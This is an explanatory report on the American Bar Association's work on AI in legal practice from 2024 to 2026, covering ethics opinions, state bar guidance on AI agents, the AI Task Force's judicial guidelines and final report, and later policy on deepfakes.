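In its 2026 column, the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office, which handles the ABA's relations with Congress, wrote that "updated guidance is expected as AI tools continue to develop". This added little, since the ethics committee had already written much the same in Opinion 512 and the column gives no date or subject for the new guidance.

As of early December 2026, the committee does not seem to have issued a second opinion devoted to AI, though it has issued opinions on other subjects. *ABA Publishes a new Ethics Opinion* (2026) summarized Formal Opinion 520, on giving information to former clients, in January. In November, Hudson (2026) reported in *Client insists on lying in loan application?* on another opinion, about clients who intend to commit a crime or fraud.

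Lawyers have begun to use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and choose the next one themselves. The usual advice to check the AI's answer fits agents poorly. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) argued that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions", with a degree of autonomy that the Model Rules do not directly address. Meyers is chief executive of the law firm Akerman, and Adler is its director of AI governance.

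State bars have started to fill the gap. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar decided that law firms may, with qualifications, use AI agents to deal with prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on December 3 that the Florida Bar had proposed an opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The part about negotiation closely follows Opinion 512. California has replaced its 2023 guidance altogether, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026).

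In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national framework on AI in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The ABA's ethics committee could not make this change by issuing an opinion. The House of Delegates would have to amend the rules, and each state would then decide whether to follow. The AI Task Force had taken the opposite view in 2024, finding the existing rules "comprehensive enough" for generative AI, but that position was easier to maintain before AI agents came into use.

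The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the fullest of the new documents, with 96 pages and 20 guidelines. The bar's aims included keeping legal decisions "in human hands" and reducing bias, according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026). Several guidelines cover subjects outside Opinion 512's main list of duties, such as conflicts of interest, AI recording of conversations, and systems that can act on their own. New York agrees with the ABA on hourly billing. Lawyers may not charge for time that AI saved them or for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

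New York also divided the work differently. Its committee on AI and emerging technologies wrote the guidelines through an ethics group that included the law professor Roy Simon. The state bar's House of Delegates approved them on October 31, 2026. The result resembles the model standard that SciTech suggested to the ABA's House in 2019.

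## The Task Force's second year, its closure and what followed, 2024 to 2026

The AI Task Force began its second bar year in August 2024 under a new ABA president, William Bay. It produced guidelines for judges and a final report before it closed.

### Guidelines for judges

After criticizing judges' inconsistent orders on lawyers' use of AI in its first year, the Task Force turned in its second to judges' own use of AI. Six people wrote its *Guidelines for U.S. Judicial Officers Regarding the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law* (2025) lists them as Maura Grossman and the judges Herbert Dixon, Allison Goddard, Xavier Rodriguez, Scott Schlegel and Samuel Thumma. Grossman, Dixon and Schlegel had led the Task Force's working group on the courts in the first year. None of the six was one of the past SciTech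 chairs on the Task Force.

The guidelines let AI assist judges but not replace their judgment. Judges alone are responsible for decisions issued in their names, and they must always verify AI output independently, as LawNext reported. They should also keep confidential and personal information out of prompts, because developers could train models on it or reveal it to third parties.

This is stricter about verification than Opinion 512, which does not always require lawyers to check everything. The difference makes sense because the other side or the judge may catch a mistake in a lawyer's brief, but a mistake in a ruling takes effect unless someone gets the ruling changed.

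According to *American Bar Association's AI Task Force concludes work with new report* (So, 2025), the guidelines describe AI as incapable of reasoning, judgment or discretion. This is a weaker argument, because the claim about reasoning has dated quickly. But the rule that judges must decide cases themselves doesn't depend on that claim, since the law gives judges that power however well software reasons.

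The House of Delegates does not appear to have voted on the guidelines. They are advice that judges and courts may follow if they find it persuasive.

### The final report

The Task Force released its 56-page Year 2 report on December 15, 2025, about four months after its last bar year ended. Bay, by then the ABA's immediate past president, wrote the introduction. The report's main conclusion was that lawyers had stopped debating whether to use AI and now needed to work out how to use and supervise it.

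The Task Force found that lawyers had started with fairly low-risk tasks, such as summarizing documents and writing first drafts, and that some were moving on to AI agents. It warned of a growing gap between firms that can afford secure AI systems and the staff to run them, and firms that cannot. Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025) also lists the erosion of junior lawyers' skills among the report's main concerns.

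In its report, the Task Force was more hopeful about access to justice. It cited more than 100 documented uses of AI in legal aid, collected by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim of Berkeley's law school, and two companies' programs that offer public-interest organizations free or discounted legal technology. Still, the most reliable tools are expensive, and the Task Force wanted lawyers to keep talking to developers about the cost.

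The report's figures on law schools came from the same small survey as the year before. Over 80 percent of the schools that replied offered AI labs or clinics, but Joe Stephens, who teaches law at Texas Tech, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) that over 80 percent of law schools now offer them.

The Task Force also discussed who should be liable when AI causes harm: the developer, the data supplier, the organization that deployed the system, or the person who relied on its output. It expected courts to settle many of these questions case by case, without comprehensive regulation. This was more a prediction than a recommendation, but it is in tension with Resolution 604, in which the ABA had urged legislatures to write accountability for AI into law. Stephens thought it risky to wait for the courts, because old ideas of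 fault and intent become harder to apply as AI acts more independently.

In the last part of the report, several contributors warned that sudden advances toward human-level or superhuman AI could leave legal institutions unprepared. They wrote that the consequences could be catastrophic if AI governance fell behind the technology. The Year 1 report had mostly introduced tools that lawyers already had, so this widened the subject considerably.

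In a passage that LawNext quotes, Stephen Wu, a past SciTech chair, wrote that lawyers would help govern AI by making sure that organizations obey the law and control their legal risks. Above all, they would protect the rule of law, including in the "development, use, and behavior of AI systems". Lawyers usually advise the people who build or use a product, but the word "behavior" also covers whether the system itself acts lawfully. Wu did not say in that passage how lawyers would ensure that it does.

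Interest in advanced AI extended beyond the Task Force. Pierce Atwood's *Vivek Rao and Matt Stein Presenters at ABA Webinar* advertised an ABA program that approached AI regulation through *AI 2027*, a 2025 report projecting rapid AI progress and major disruption to society. The program also covered state laws, biometric technology and AI agents.

The Year 2 report lists AI programs and events from across the association, according to ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report*. News coverage of the report mentioned none of SciTech's programs. LawNext quoted Wu as an adviser to the Task Force but did not mention his work in the Section.

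### The handover to the Center for Innovation

When the Task Force closed, the ABA passed its work to the Center for Innovation, not to SciTech.

Descriptions of the Center's new job vary. LawNext wrote that the Center was responsible for carrying out the Task Force's findings and recommendations, and So wrote that it would implement strategic goals based on them. The ABA's Governmental Affairs Office described a more modest role in its 2026 ABA Journal column, saying the Center would be a "central resource" for AI-related content, guidance and expertise. A central resource can collect and publish material without having to persuade courts, law firms or other ABA bodies to change anything.

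The Center's known work in 2026 fits the modest description better. On May 18 and 19 the ABA held a virtual conference on AI in legal practice. The American Bar Association's *2026 AI and the Practice of Law Summit* lists the Center as the contact. The conference ran for four hours each afternoon, with panels, short talks and workshops for lawyers, technologists, law firm leaders and the staff who manage legal departments. Its aim was "safe, effective adoption" of AI in legal practice. The Center had held its first summit on the subject in 2024, so the program predates the handover.

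The ABA does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose the Center. In his article for Bloomberg Government, Stephens wrote that he thought AI had become too big a job for one group, and that the ABA was signaling that AI was now part of everyday legal work and no longer a special project. This may explain why the ABA did not renew the Task Force, but it does not explain why the ABA chose the Center, which is also one group.

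A more likely reason is that the Center was already doing similar work. Apart from the summit, it was compiling a list of state bars' AI task forces with the ABA's Center for Bar Leadership, according to the American Bar Association's *State AI Task Force Information*. The Year 2 report was also mostly about how lawyers and courts should use AI, which is the subject of the Center's summits. SciTech's interests are broader and include the law that applies to its members' clients. The ABA may also have wanted to avoid favoring one section when several had their own AI programs.

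### The sections' work after August 2024

SciTech kept all its programs in the handover because the Task Force had never taken any of them over. In October 2024, SciTech held its AI and Robotics National Institute with the Section of Intellectual Property Law. The Task Force had co-sponsored the event a year earlier.

SciTech also devoted the winter 2026 issue of The SciTech Lawyer to the responsible use of AI, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with American Bar Association*. The issue covered how AI was changing legal practice and the ethical and regulatory concerns that followed. The Section and the Task Force thus each released a publication on much the same subject within a few months of each other.

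In 2026, the ABA published two books on AI by people who had led its earlier work. One was *A Lawyer's Guide to AI* (Henshon, 2026), by Matthew Henshon, who co-chaired SciTech's AI and Robotics Committee in 2024. The 270-page book introduces lawyers to ten concepts and traces the origins of AI back centuries before ChatGPT.

The other was by Ted Claypoole, a vice chair of the Task Force. In *Think Like a Lawyer About Artificial Intelligence*, Claypoole (2026) sorts AI by what it does, such as generating text, making decisions, identifying people or fighting wars, and suggests how lawmakers could regulate several of these uses. He also asks whether AI should have legal rights, a question Resolution 604 had treated as settled three years earlier. The booksellers' descriptions list the ABA as publisher and do not name a section, so the two books are better evidence of these authors' own work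 than of their sections' work.

The Business Law Section's AI podcast, *Mind the Gap*, gave business lawyers a place to discuss AI regardless of who was ABA president.

Other ABA writing from 2026 is harder to assign to a section. Currier (2026) reprinted, under the same title, part of *AI in the Trenches and on the Bench*, an ABA article that five authors published on April 8. They covered the familiar duties of competence, communication and confidentiality, but wrote that lawyers must be open with clients about the use of AI in their matters. This advice is closer to the Task Force's 2024 position and differs slightly from the ethics committee's Opinion 512 of the same year, under which the duty to tell clients depends on the facts.

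### Congress and the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force

In 2024 the AI Task Force and the Governmental Affairs Office helped host a "crash course" for members of Congress and their staffs on generative AI, data privacy, security risks and the effects of AI on the legal system.

In 2025 the AI Task Force worked with the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, the Center for Innovation and the Standing Committee on Law and National Security to present a webinar on deepfakes for congressional offices. The speakers discussed the problems that convincing fake audio and video cause for the legal system, and the ethical difficulties lawmakers and lawyers face in responding. SciTech was not a host, although its 2023 National Institute had included a session on deepfakes.

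The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force has outlasted the AI Task Force and was still getting new leaders in September 2026. In Law360's *ABA Cyber Task Force Co-Chair Eyes AI Education Boost*, its incoming co-chair, Kate Growley, said it was well placed to help lawyers protect client data and use new AI tools effectively. Protecting client data has been part of its job from the start. Helping lawyers use AI overlaps with the Center's work, and nothing in the ABA's structure prevents both groups from doing it.

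### Who sponsors AI policy

The House adopted at least two AI policies after the Task Force's first year, both on deepfakes. In 2025 it called for a federal law against using AI to copy people's voices or likenesses without their permission, while protecting free speech and privacy. The Governmental Affairs Office's column does not name the sponsor. It may have been the Section of Intellectual Property Law, but that is only a guess based on the subject.

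The ABA relied on the policy to support the No Fakes Act, a bill that would make people and companies liable for distributing digital replicas they know the person shown did not authorize. In April 2025 the office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the ABA's support in a press release. A task force report could not have given the ABA the same standing to back a bill.

The second policy, Resolution 508, urges officials at every level of government to prevent and reduce the dangers of generative AI and deepfakes in the abuse of students. The American Bar Association's *Daily Journal* (2026), which lists the House's actions on February 9, 2026, shows that the Civil Rights and Social Justice Section submitted it with eight other bodies, including the commissions on domestic and sexual violence, on women in the profession and on disability rights. Neither SciTech nor the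 Cybersecurity Legal Task Force was a sponsor.

SciTech did not sponsor or co-sponsor anything else at that meeting either. The ethics committee's proposal there was on another subject. The House adopted the committee's new version of the Model Rule on clients who have difficulty making decisions.

The House also changed its procedures to require sponsors to properly check the citations in their resolutions and reports. The *Daily Journal* gives no reason for the change and does not mention AI, though false citations generated by AI had made the problem familiar to lawyers by then.

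The next meeting was in August 2026. The measures highlighted in Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures* concerned oversight of the bar exam and support for law schools at historically Black colleges and universities. SciTech's last known sponsorship of an AI resolution was therefore in February 2023, when it co-sponsored Resolution 604. The last AI resolution it is known to have started itself was Resolution 112 in 2019.

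This may reflect the resolutions' changing subjects rather than a loss of interest in policy at SciTech. The first AI resolutions were about AI in general or lawyers' use of it, so a section of technology lawyers was an obvious sponsor. The newer ones deal with specific harms to particular groups, and the bodies that already work for those groups have taken the lead. Resolution 700, on pretrial risk assessment, was an early example of a resolution with such a narrow subject.

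### The 2026 reorganization

Barbara Howard, a family lawyer from Cincinnati, became president of the ABA on August 4, 2026. Law360's *New ABA Chief Seeks To 'Streamline' Org, Defend Democracy* reported that in her one-year term she wanted to defend democracy around the midterm elections and reorganize the association to run more efficiently. She had previously chaired the House and led the Strategic Planning Committee, according to Global Legal Post's *New ABA president pledges to protect voting rights as midterm elections loom*.

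A reorganization could affect AI work, since several ABA bodies run overlapping programs on it. As of early December 2026, however, there is no known announced plan to merge, close or change SciTech or the Center for Innovation. In February, Howard told the House that she would follow the ABA's strategic plan, which aims to keep the association a home for all lawyers and the voice of the profession (ABA Journal, *Now is not the time to walk back the progress that we have made*). This gives little information about any particular section. *ABA President Barbara Howard says association will continue to prioritize the defense of democracy* (Robert, 2026) describes her first months in office mainly in terms of voting rights, civil rights and the rule of law.

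Howard could not close SciTech on her own, because only the House can close a section. The House's Committee on Scope and Correlation of Work studies the structure and work of sections, committees and other ABA bodies and recommends changes to the House or the Board of Governors. The committee's members serve for five years, according to ABA Journal's *ABA Notices* (2026), so most will still be serving when Howard's term ends in August 2027.
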